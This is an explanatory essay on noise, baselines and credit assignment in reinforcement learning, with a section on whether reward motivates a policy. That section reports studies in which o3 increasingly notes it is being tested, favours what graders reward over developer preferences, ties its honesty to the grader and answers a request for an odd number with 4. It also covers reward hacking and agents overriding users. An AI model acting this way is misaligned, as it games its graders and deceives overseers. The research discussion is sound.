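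The umbrella example shows a larger change. Carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home earn the same reward on average, but only the reward for carrying varies with the weather. The objective with the variance penalty gives carrying a value of −1/2 and leaving a value of 0, so the policy learns to leave the umbrella. Filtering is no longer harmless, because it can remove this preference. If the program subtracts 1/2 from every reward on rainy days and adds 1/2 on dry days, both choices earn +1/2 on half of all days and −1/2 on the other half, so their variances are equal. A developer who wants a cautious policy should therefore apply the penalty to the original reward, and use the recorded weather only to make the gradient estimate less noisy.

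### Whether reward motivates a policy

A bonus motivates a manager because she wants the money. Whether reward motivates a policy in a similar way is disputed. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that in general it does not. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it, because training has strengthened a tendency to deal with trash.

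Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that pursue it, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that have it as their goal. If a system in training gets a reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching that place.

Turner limits the argument to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without planning. Value iteration, which calculates the long-run reward available from every state and acts on the result, does lead to the highest reward when its conditions hold. The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and this disagreement led to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner also noted that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This is a large gap,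 because such a model has read about rewards and graders before it receives any reward. His own account allows that training could strengthen the model's thoughts about reward. He writes that if a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the experience strengthens the thoughts about reward as well.

In its behavioral selection model, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that we should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought that lead to behaviour which causes training to select those patterns. Caring about the task and caring about the grade can both meet this condition, so which one a system acquires is an empirical question.

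Recent evidence comes largely from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined part of the model's reinforcement learning before any safety training. The share of alignment test runs in which the model remarked that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. Reasoning about graders and oversight also became more common in capability tests. In one of these, it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. By release, the frequency of such reasoning had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% in that test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the larger fall meant that the model had stopped reasoning this way or had stopped putting it into words.

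A model can mention its grader without acting on the thought. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how the models' behavior changed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One set implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code while the developer prefers ordinary loops, and the other implied the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used the compact form measures how far the model favors what graders reward over what the developer prefers.

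This gap widened from the early to the late stages of o3's training, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. This version's gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend in a simpler setting, where hints about reward gained influence relative to direct instructions as training went on.

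These experiments make it hard to argue that reward only selects among behaviours in current language models. They do not show that a model would give up the task for the sake of the reward number, as Turner's definition requires, and Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between valuing a grader's approval for itself and seeking it for some other purpose. One of their examples comes close, though. A version of the model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray data describing a grader that rewards even numbers, and answered 4.

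The dispute makes no difference to the effect of noise. The policy gradient depends on the actions, their probabilities and the rewards, whatever reasoning produced the actions. A model that seeks reward still needs no extra reward for bearing risk if training gives it no aversion to risk. But it can respond to its beliefs about the reward rule before any update, as an employee responds to beliefs about a pay rule. The difference may appear only after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

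### Principals and agents in AI research

Since 2016, AI researchers have disagreed about how much of the principal–agent problem applies to machines. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wrote that employees have desires of their own, but that misalignment in AI arises "entirely from the information asymmetry" between principal and agent. If we could describe the correct reward, we could program it into the machine. In their model, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot therefore lacks information, whereas in Holmström's model the owner doesn't know what the manager did.

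Their argument doesn't need effort costs or risk aversion, but it does need a machine that pursues whatever reward the designer specifies, and a learned policy may not do that. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a system was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, but the system learned to run to the right. "Entirely" is therefore too strong for systems that acquire their goals through training.

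Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, drew a closer parallel between rewards and incomplete contracts. Contracts leave things out because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Designers of rewards face similar limits. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a designer can in principle give an AI system the designer's own goal, so that it needs no incentive to cooperate. But once training has begun with an imperfect reward, the system and the designer can work against each other. They call such a system "weakly strategic", and "strongly strategic" if it could also rewrite its reward or manipulate people. The parallel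 holds even though a learned policy has no aversion to effort or risk and no right to refuse, because it requires only a gap between the measure and what people value.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the same literature to argue against the AI researcher Paul Christiano's fear that increasingly capable systems will pursue easily measured goals until people lose control. Hanson observes that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and risk aversion, but that greater intelligence is not one of them. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with cleverer advisers.

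Hanson is right that ability alone does not create a conflict of interest. But the modest losses in these models depend on what the principal knows. In the basic model, the principal knows all the agent's possible actions and their consequences, and designs the contract accordingly. Christiano is concerned about strategies that nobody anticipated. Economists have studied a version of this problem. Dütting and colleagues describe work by Carroll (2015) in which the principal knows only some of the agent's actions, and the contract with the best guaranteed outcome pays the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward. That guarantee holds only if the principal can measure what it values, which Christiano doubts. We therefore can't tell from this literature whether the losses from highly capable AI would be small.

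There may also be more than one principal. Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue that a language model already has dispositions when a user delegates a task to it, and the user can't simply train them away. In their shopping experiment, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were acting for. Those models are now old, but the argument applies whenever one company trains a model and somebody else gives it work. In that situation, the user's position is closer to an employer's than the developer's is.

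Two papers from 2026 model reward design as a problem of moral hazard, the economists' term for the conflict when one party can't observe another's actions. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) replaces the cost of effort with a fixed budget of resources. A system divides the budget among several aspects of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The system's behaviour gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the designer's true aims. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the resources spent on it, and λ is one half. If the evaluation covers only the first aspect and gives it its true weight, the system splits a budget of 10 into 8 and 2 instead of 5 and 5, and total quality falls by about 5%.

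Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable for any optimised system, but their conclusion assumes that λ is above zero. They propose estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, so the assumption is testable, and λ could turn out to be small in some systems. They also argue that the problem grows as systems use more tools, because 10 tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, and each pair that interacts can go wrong in a new way. This count doesn't reflect how much each unmeasured aspect matters. The model doesn't require the system to be risk-averse or to have a right to refuse, only to behave as if it were maximising something. However, the model contains no noise, so it applies to what a measure leaves out and not to the outside factors that a measure includes.

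Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, avoid the dispute about motives by defining training as "incentivizing" a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely. One model, the solver, answers questions, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains Ω from a persuasive but wrong answer, because earlier training may have favoured such answers. Auditing deters such answers if the probability of an audit, multiplied by the difference in reward between a good and a bad audited answer, exceeds Ω. If that difference is 2 and Ω is 0.5, the auditor has to check more than a quarter of the answers. Stronger penalties make bad answers rarer, which also gives the auditor less reason to check.

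Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training, using only samples of how the two models behaved. On programming tasks with a small language model, they report up to 52% fewer hallucinations (confident wrong answers) than with their best alternatives. Ω corresponds to the manager's private interest, but it represents a bias that training created and further training can remove. The argument does not assume that the principal knows any probabilities in advance, which is the assumption that most clearly fails for machine learning.

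### Four predictions

The policy gradient and the parts of the contract analysis that carry over give four predictions about a policy that learns to maximise its average reward.

1. A measure made only of outside factors gives no expected improvement. Single runs may still get better or worse by chance, so a test has to average over many of them. A consistent improvement would mean that the measure depends on the policy's actions after all, or that the learning rule does not follow the policy gradient.

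2. Adding an outside term to a useful reward leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that in any given situation the term is independent of the action. This does not cover an outside factor that changes which action is best, as rain does for the umbrella.

3. The added term costs samples. The number needed for a given precision rises in proportion to the variance of the gradient estimate, and with a fixed budget the final policy may be worse.

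4. Recorded outside factors can recover part of that cost, if the program can estimate their effect and the policy's actions have not changed them.

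## Mobile networks and video streaming: filtering out recorded conditions

A mobile phone operator can adjust many settings on its network, such as the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band. The operator could judge these settings by the percentage of customers with a slow connection, but that percentage also depends heavily on how many people are using the network, where they are and what they are doing. A big news event can slow everyone's connection even if the settings are perfect. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to learn good settings without waiting for these influences to average out.

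Their method removes the part of the reward that the system cannot affect and trains on the rest. In the same year, Mao and colleagues left the reward unchanged and made the baseline depend on the recorded conditions. The neural networks in these experiments were small by today's standards, but the arithmetic behind both methods does not depend on a network's size.

### Splitting the reward

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information that describes the situation at one moment. For the mobile network, it includes the number of active users and the quality of the radio channel. Dietterich and colleagues divide the state into an exogenous part x, whose next value depends only on its present value, and an endogenous part e, whose next value can depend on e, x and the action a. The probability of the next state then factorises:

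P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

The exogenous state x can affect the endogenous state e, but not the reverse. For example, a crowd at a stadium congests the network, but the congestion doesn't change the size of the crowd. The reward must also be the sum of an exogenous reward that depends only on x and an endogenous reward that can depend on e, x and the action a.

Under these conditions, the best policy for the endogenous reward is also the best policy for the total reward. The expected total is the sum of the expected exogenous and endogenous rewards. No policy can affect x, so the expected exogenous reward is the same for every policy, and subtracting it leaves their ranking unchanged.

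The formal proof works backwards from the last step. At that step, the exogenous reward is the same for every action, so only the endogenous reward matters to the choice. One step earlier, the action affects neither the current exogenous reward nor the next value of x, so the expected future exogenous reward is also the same for every action. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

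The policy still has to observe x, because a setting that works well at night may work poorly at rush hour. This effect of x depends on the action too, so it belongs to the endogenous reward, like the effect of rain in the umbrella example. Dietterich and colleagues therefore let every system in their experiments observe the whole state and changed only the reward.

### When the outside part is worth keeping

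Removing the exogenous reward never changes which policy is best, but it can make learning slower. Write Bx for the total exogenous reward over a trial and Be for the total endogenous reward. The variance of their sum is

Var(Bx + Be) = Var(Bx) + Var(Be) + 2 Cov(Bx, Be)

Training on the endogenous reward alone leaves a variance of Var(Be). This is smaller than the variance of the sum exactly when

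Var(Bx) > −2 Cov(Bx, Be)

If the two parts are uncorrelated, the right-hand side is zero and removal always reduces the variance. If they tend to rise together, removal reduces it even more. Removal can increase the variance only if one part tends to be high when the other is low, because the outside term then cancels some of the other noise.

Suppose a policy runs an ice-cream stand, and its reward is the stand's takings plus those of a soup stand next door, which the policy can't influence. Half of all days are warm and the rest are cold. Ice-cream takings are $200 above their average on warm days and $200 below it on cold days. Soup takings are $100 below their average on warm days and $100 above it on cold days. The combined takings therefore differ from their average by only $100, and dropping the soup takings from the reward would double the swings. In units of $100, Var(Bx) is 1 and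 −2 Cov(Bx, Be) is 4, so the condition fails.

If soup takings moved by $500, the combined takings would vary by $300 and the soup would be worth removing. The break-even point is a $400 swing in soup takings, twice the swing in ice cream takings.

Dietterich and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value, to convert variance into a number of trials. Var/(δε²) trials are enough to estimate the expected reward of a fixed policy to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. In the first version of the example, an estimate to within $50 with a 10% probability of error takes at most 40 days using the combined takings and at most 160 using the ice-cream takings alone.

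This result compares upper bounds on the number of trials rather than the number actually needed, and it applies only to evaluating one fixed policy. Learning also requires comparing actions. Dietterich and colleagues argue that the difficulty of evaluating a policy is closely related to that of estimating a policy gradient, but their theorem does not cover gradient estimation.

Another option, besides keeping or removing the whole outside term, is to subtract the effect of recorded conditions. If the owner of the ice-cream stand records the temperature, she can subtract its effect on both stands. In this example that leaves no noise, however much soup takings vary. The covariance condition matters when a developer can identify an outside reward but has no estimate of how the same conditions affect everything else.

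### Finding the outside part in data

Dietterich and colleagues developed a method for cases where the developer does not know which variables the system cannot affect. The system first explores for a while with the full reward, and the method then looks for those variables in records of that exploration. Each record contains the state, action, reward and next state.

The method then searches for combinations of the state variables that seem to evolve on their own. It uses combinations because the recorded variables may mix outside influences with the system's own effects. A combination passes if its present value predicts its next value and neither the action nor the rest of the state improves the prediction. Testing for every possible kind of dependence is difficult, so the method uses partial correlation, which measures the linear relationship between two quantities after accounting for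 others.

The global algorithm searches by assuming that the whole state is exogenous, then trying smaller and smaller parts until one passes the test. A faster stepwise algorithm looks for one combination at a time. It finds a combination that the action does not seem to affect, then checks that the rest of the state does not affect it either. The second check is necessary because an action can work indirectly. For example, a new setting might lengthen a queue immediately and increase complaints an hour later. Complaints would then look independent of the latest action even though the system had caused them.

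Finally, a linear regression predicts the reward from the exogenous variables. The method subtracts this prediction, and the remainder becomes the new reward.

Mistakes in the search are more serious than noise because they can change what the system learns to do. If slow connections drive customers away, for example, the number of active users partly depends on the settings. A method that treats this number as exogenous may filter out some of the harm that bad settings cause. Partial correlation can also miss a nonlinear effect. If an action raises a variable in half of all situations and lowers it equally in the other half, the average correlation may be zero.

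A variable looks exogenous in the data if the system never tried the action that would have changed it. Dietterich and colleagues describe the best way to explore for such effects as an important open question.

### Results on the mobile network

The main experiment used five days of hourly data from a network with 105 cells, each the area served by one antenna. The state had five features, including the number of active users, channel quality and the share of small data packets. The action was the signal threshold for switching frequency bands, and the reward was the negative of the percentage of users with low bandwidth.

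Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator that joined pieces of the recorded data into new sequences, and experimented in it rather than on the live network. They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and favours actions with high estimates. They trained on the full reward and on the endogenous rewards that their two algorithms had found. To measure progress, they ran the policies from ten selected starting states and compared the results with those of the manufacturer's recommended settings.

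Training on either endogenous reward converged in 165 steps. By then, training on the full reward had produced 73% as much improvement, and it needed about 90 more steps to catch up. This matches the predicted effect of adding an outside term to the reward. But five days of data include few unusual events, and a simulator can't show whether customers would have reacted to the new settings.

The other experiments used artificial problems with a known true split to compare against. In one, a car looks for the fastest way to the office while the level of traffic adds a random amount to its reward. Both algorithms learned much faster than one trained on the full reward, and they matched an "oracle" trained on the true endogenous reward. This is an easy case because traffic changes the reward by the same amount on every road. Real traffic blocks some roads more than others, so part of its effect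 would have to stay in the reward for the car to learn when to take a different route.

Dietterich and colleagues also designed a problem that violates the covariance condition. The exogenous reward was highest when an exogenous quantity X was −3, and the endogenous reward was highest when a second quantity E was 3. Since X also pushed E slightly upwards, the two rewards tended to move in opposite directions. Removing the exogenous reward raised the variance by 0.153, because the variance of the total exogenous reward was 0.235 and −2 times the covariance was 0.388.

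As the theory predicts, the oracle learned more slowly than the system with the full reward. The two discovery algorithms, however, learned about as fast as that system. Dietterich and colleagues conclude that the algorithms had found additional exogenous state that nobody had noticed, which weakened the negative correlation.

The regression is another possible explanation. The oracle subtracts exactly the exogenous reward, even when this increases the noise. A least-squares regression minimizes the variance left in the rewards it is fitted to, so on those data it cannot make single rewards noisier. It also removes any linear effect that the outside conditions have on the endogenous reward. This could also help explain why the global algorithm learned faster than the oracle on a problem with 30 state variables. However, the guarantee does not extend to total rewards over many steps, so it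 does not prove this explanation.

### Later work on exogenous states

Trimponias and Dietterich continued this research in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023, revised January 2026). They define exogenous variables in terms of cause and effect, improve the algorithms for finding them, and test the approach, again on synthetic problems, with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method. It is unclear how often rewards in real applications contain a separate exogenous part that a developer could subtract.

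Outside conditions can also hinder learning without affecting the reward. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hiker on a forest trail. The birds overhead move in persistent patterns, but they are irrelevant to where the hiker should go. A learning system that treats every arrangement of birds as a new situation will need far too much experience.

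Efroni and colleagues model the state as d variables, of which at most k matter to the reward or respond to the system's actions. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 1,048,576 possible states, but if only three variables matter, there are eight relevant situations. They prove that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of trials that depends on the number of relevant situations and grows only logarithmically with d. The algorithm requires an upper limit on how many variables matter, but it does not have to be told which ones.

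They also explain why a developer can't always label the variables first and train afterwards. An action may have a large effect on a variable only in a state that takes careful planning to reach, so a test on early data would miss it. If the effect is very small, detecting it may take an impractical number of trials. Their algorithm therefore alternates between exploring and testing, and uses only variables for which it has evidence of control.

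This guarantee doesn't apply to the mobile network, because customer demand affects the reward there. A system may have to learn a different response to each level of demand, which it can't do if it ignores demand.

### A baseline that includes later events

A streaming video player faces a similar problem to the mobile operator. It repeatedly chooses the picture quality of the next part of a video. Higher quality looks better but requires more data, so playback may stall if the connection slows. A sensible choice can look like a mistake if the connection happens to fail a moment later.

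A standard baseline predicts the reward from the state at the time of the choice, so it can't account for a connection that fails afterwards. Mao and colleagues use a baseline that also depends on the later sequence of outside inputs, which for a video player is the connection's bandwidth at each moment. The policy doesn't receive this information when it acts. The training program gets it afterwards from its records or from the simulator.

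The baseline can use future bandwidth without biasing the expected update because the player's choices do not affect that bandwidth. Among trials with the same bandwidth sequence, the policy still chooses actions with its usual probabilities, and the baseline has the same value for a given observation, so it works like an ordinary baseline. This holds for every sequence, and therefore for all trials together.

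The server example shows how much noise this can remove. The reward at each step is minus the number of waiting jobs multiplied by the time since the last decision, so the total penalty is the combined time that jobs spend in the system. Suppose a good choice leads to a total of −120 if a burst of large jobs follows and −20 if few jobs follow, while a poor choice leads to −130 or −30. If both choices and both kinds of arrivals are equally common, the average is −75. With −75 as the baseline, a good choice before a burst has an advantage of −45, while a poor choice has an advantage of +45 when few jobs follow. With a separate baseline for each kind of arrivals, −125 and −25, every good choice gets +5 and every poor one −5.

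In the actual simulation, where a few jobs were extremely large, the new baseline reduced the variance of the gradient fiftyfold, and only the policy trained with it came close to the ideal rule. Mao and colleagues also built a simple example on a line of squares in which the variance with a standard baseline can be arbitrarily many times higher than with the new one.

This approach does not require the reward to split into a sum. The outside input may change the state, and with it everything that happens later. If a gust knocks a walking robot off balance, for example, it affects many later rewards, and there is no single outside term to subtract. Besides servers and video streaming, Mao and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated robot walking in the wind, another robot running over floating tiles, and a robot arm following a randomly moving target. They report more stable training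 and better final policies in all five tasks.

The baseline is hard to learn because it must predict the reward from a long sequence of inputs. Mao and colleagues first tried an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, but it did not significantly improve on the standard baseline. They got better results by replaying the same recorded bandwidth sequence many times in a simulator while the policy made different choices. The average result for that sequence then served as its baseline.

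The simplest version trains a separate baseline network for each of a fixed set of sequences. A more flexible version uses meta-learning to train a general baseline that can adapt to a new sequence after a few trials. Both need conditions that the developer can repeat. This is easy in a simulator and possible with some machines, for example by applying the same series of forces to a robot repeatedly, but the operator of a live mobile network can't recreate the crowd of users from an earlier day.

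### When hindsight hides a mistake

The baseline becomes misleading if it includes later events that the action has influenced. Suppose the video player chooses high or low quality with equal probability, and the connection is equally likely to be fast or slow. Low quality always earns a reward of 1. High quality earns 3 on a fast connection and −3 on a slow one, where the video stalls. High quality therefore earns 0 on average, so the player should learn to choose low quality.

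A developer could record either the connection speed or whether the video stalled. Both seem to describe conditions during the trial, and in each case the baseline would be the average reward under the recorded condition.

| Choice and connection | Reward | Advantage if the baseline uses the connection | Advantage if the baseline uses stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, fast | 3 | 1 | 4/3 |
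| Low quality, fast | 1 | −1 | −2/3 |
| High quality, slow | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Low quality, slow | 1 | 2 | −2/3 |

The score is +1/2 for high quality and −1/2 for low quality. When the baseline depends on the connection, the expected gradient is −1/4, which correctly favours low quality. The expected gradient would be the same with no baseline, and the variance is half what it would be with the overall mean reward as the baseline.

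If the baseline takes stalls into account, the expected gradient is +1/3, so training would make the player choose high quality more often, although this is the worse choice. The baseline predicts a reward of −3 whenever the video stalls, so training attributes the stall to chance and does not penalize the player's choice, which was partly responsible.

Download speeds recorded from real players can reflect the player's choices as well as network conditions. A small download may finish before the connection reaches full speed, so the measured speed depends partly on the video quality the player chose. A simulator with a fixed bandwidth sequence avoids this problem, but measurements from real players may not.

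The counterfactual credit assignment method of Mesnard and colleagues is designed to learn which later information is safe to use in the baseline. One neural network summarises what happened after the action, and the summary goes into the baseline. A second network predicts the action from the state and the summary. If its predictions are more accurate than the policy's own probabilities, the summary contains information about the action, and training penalises the first network for that.

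In the video example, a summary that records stalls would fail this test. A stall means the player must have chosen high quality, whereas the policy gave that choice a probability of only 1/2. A summary of the connection speed would pass because knowing the speed leaves both choices equally likely. The developer doesn't have to list the outside factors in advance, which is useful when nobody has recorded them separately. But if the second network is too weak to detect the traces of an action in the summary, the baseline can remove some of the action's effect.

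### Separating skill from luck

Pan and Schölkopf instead divide the result itself into skill and luck. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s under the current policy, and Q(s,a) the expected total after taking action a there. The skill in an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much the action raised or lowered the expected total. Luck is the difference between what was expected after the action and what then happened. For one step with reward r and next state s′, it is r + V(s′) − Q(s,a).

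Adding skill and luck gives r + V(s′) − V(s). Over a whole trial, the values of the intermediate states cancel, so the total reward equals the expected total at the start plus all the skill and luck terms. If later rewards are discounted, the same identity holds with the usual discount factors.

In the video example, V is 1/2. Choosing high quality has a skill of −1/2, because its average reward is 0. Luck adds 3 if the connection is fast and subtracts 3 if it is slow, so the reward is either 3 or −3. Choosing low quality has a skill of +1/2 and involves no luck. A player that chose high quality and earned 3 therefore made the worse choice and was lucky.

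In this example, only high quality exposes the player to the connection's speed, so luck depends on the action and would not qualify as an ordinary baseline. Removing it still introduces no bias, because its average is zero after each action. Another problem with the stall baseline is that removing it does introduce bias, because its average is lower after high quality than after low quality.

If the training program could subtract luck exactly, every trial in the example would give a gradient of −1/4, with no noise. But this requires the true values of Q and V, which would already show which action was better. In practice, the program has to estimate them from the same noisy results, and errors in the estimates can bias the updates. The decomposition is most useful when the estimates can draw on many earlier trials, including those from older versions of the policy.

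Skill in this sense also depends on what the policy could observe. If the player could measure the connection speed before choosing, but still chose at random, high quality would have a skill of +1 on a fast connection and −2 on a slow one. What was luck for a player that couldn't measure the speed would then be partly a matter of judgement, as a rise in the oil price is for an executive who can foresee it.

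### Language-model agents on live websites

Language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, often work in conditions they don't control. An agent that books a trip may fail because an airline's website is down or fares rose overnight. If the reward is 1 for a successful booking and 0 for a failure, a careful plan and a careless one can both earn 0 in such conditions.

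Training methods like GRPO make several attempts at the same task and compare each result with the group's average. This accounts for the difficulty of the task, but not for outside events that differ between attempts. If one attempt runs during an outage and another runs an hour later, the difference between their results partly reflects the outage. Training could repeat inputs, as the server and video experiments did, by giving every attempt in a group the same recorded fares and outages.

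Suppose the website is down half the time, and every attempt fails while it is down. When it is working, a good plan succeeds with probability 0.8 and a poor plan with probability 0.4. If the agent uses both plans equally often, the overall success rate is 0.3 and the variance of the reward is 0.21. Subtracting a baseline of 0 during outages and 0.6 at other times reduces the variance to 0.12. The difference between the plans still contributes the same amount to the expected gradient, so the agent needs a little over half as many samples.

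A developer might go further and drop all attempts made during outages. That would be harmless in this simple example, because no action makes a difference when the site is down. But real agents have other options, such as trying a different airline or telling the user about the problem. An agent that never trains on attempts made during outages can't learn when to do these things.

The records also have to come from a source that the agent's actions don't affect. A website may block an agent that sends too many requests, and in the agent's browser the block can look just like an outage. If the baseline discounts every failed connection, it will also discount the ones the agent caused, as the stall baseline did for the video player. A separate program that checks whether the website is working for other visitors would be a better source, as long as the agent's requests don't slow the site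 down for everyone.

Replaying recorded conditions works less well when an agent's actions change what happens next. A saved copy of a website contains only the pages that somebody recorded, and a new plan may need others. The agent can also change fares and seat availability, for instance by taking the last cheap seat so that the price goes up. The developer then needs a simulator that models these effects, and must treat events as outside factors only if they would have been the same whatever the agent did.

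## Several agents sharing one reward

For each member of a team, the other members are an outside factor, because they affect the shared result and the member doesn't control what they do. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) shows that partners who divide what they produce and can't observe each other's effort generally work too little, however they divide it.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof that no sharing rule that pays out exactly what a team produces can make every partner's effort efficient. Each partner bears the cost of his own effort, which is efficient when one more unit would cost him as much as it adds to output. He will work that much only if he receives all of the extra output. But the shares of an extra dollar must add up to one dollar, so the partners can't all receive the whole of it. The full proof also covers rules with sudden jumps, such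 as bonuses. If output falls slightly short, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. Those cuts would add up to more than the missing output.

Suppose ten partners each add one unit of output per unit of effort, and effort e costs a partner e²/2. The efficient effort is 1, which leaves a total surplus of 5 after costs. If the partners split the output equally, each gets a tenth of what he adds, so he chooses an effort of 0.1, and the total surplus falls to 0.95.

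An outside owner can solve this problem by breaking the balanced budget. The owner pays each partner 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise, and keeps the rest. A partner who slacks saves at most 0.5 in effort and loses 0.9 in pay. Holmström concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. However, Rasmusen's *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987) showed that this remedy does not generally secure efficient effort from risk-averse partners. A "massacre" contract, which balances the budget by punishing all partners but one after a bad result, can sometimes secure it.

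Jointly trained policies need not have this problem, because both of its causes can be absent. A training program can give all ten policies the full team reward, since a number can be copied without being divided, so each policy's reward includes everything it adds. Effort also doesn't reduce a policy's reward unless the designer penalizes it. If computing time matters, the designer can deduct it from the team's reward, and every policy will then give it the same weight. Learning from a noisy result is still difficult.

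### One agent among a hundred

Suppose 100 agents share a reward that is the sum of their independent contributions, each with a variance of 1. The variances add up, so the reward has a variance of 100. One agent is choosing between two actions, and the better one contributes 0.2 more on average. If the agent tries both equally often and can see its own contribution, it needs about 400 trials to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.1. If it sees only the shared reward, it needs about 40,000.

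All the agents can learn from the same trials, so the team needs 40,000 trials in total, not 40,000 per agent. That is still a hundred times as many as with separate rewards.

Separate rewards for each agent are often unavailable or harmful. In a game like soccer, a pass that leads to a goal has no value of its own, and an agent rewarded only for its own goals may never pass. Designers therefore want a reward that is less noisy than the team's result but still makes each agent work for the team.

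### Difference rewards

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed subtracting what the team would have achieved without the agent. In the simplest case, where everyone acts once, agent i receives

D_i = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a default action)

Here a is the list of everyone's actions and G is the team's result. The default might be to do nothing. In the example with 100 agents, the contributions of the other 99 appear in both terms and cancel, so the agent again needs 400 trials.

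The subtraction also preserves the agent's incentive, even when the agents' actions interact. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if agent i switches actions while the others keep theirs the same, D_i changes by exactly as much as G.

Wolpert and Tumer judge a reward by whether it is factored and by its learnability. A reward is factored if a change by one agent alone raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's result. Learnability measures how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own action compared with everyone else's. Their paper *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* defines it, in essence, as the difference in expected reward between two actions divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, this is 0.2/10 = 0.02 for the team reward and 0.2/1 = 0.2 for the difference reward. The number of trials needed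 is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so the difference reward needs a hundredth as many trials as the team reward.

The team reward is always factored, but its learnability falls as the team grows. Wolpert and colleagues compared it with two alternatives in a simulation where 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y·e^(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors. In the best arrangement, six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 go on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing.

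One of the alternatives divided each night's value equally among its visitors. If an agent moved from the crowded night to one of the groups of six, its share would rise from almost nothing to 0.31, although the value of the night it joined would fall from 2.21 to 2.18. This reward is therefore not factored. In the simulation, the agents spread themselves evenly over the week and spoiled every night. The rule shares out the whole result, as a partnership does, and it fails even though going to the bar takes no effort. With a difference reward, the same agent would get about −0.03 for moving and almost exactly 0 for staying, so it would stay.

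In a typical run, the team's result after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with the equal split. The team reward led to the best arrangement only after 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward took. In a version where only one night counted, the team reward took five times as long as the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues had calculated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable in this problem, which correctly predicted that it would be faster, but not by how much.

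### The counterfactual baseline of COMA

The bar has a known formula, so a program can easily calculate what would have happened without one visitor. Most tasks have no such formula, so the designer needs a simulator, an extra simulation for each agent, and a sensible default action, which can be hard to choose.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a learned prediction. Their method, COMA, trains a central neural network called a critic to predict the team's future reward Q from the state s and everyone's actions. The critic is a training aid, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. The advantage of agent i's action is

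A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(b) · Q(s, a with b in place of agent i's action)

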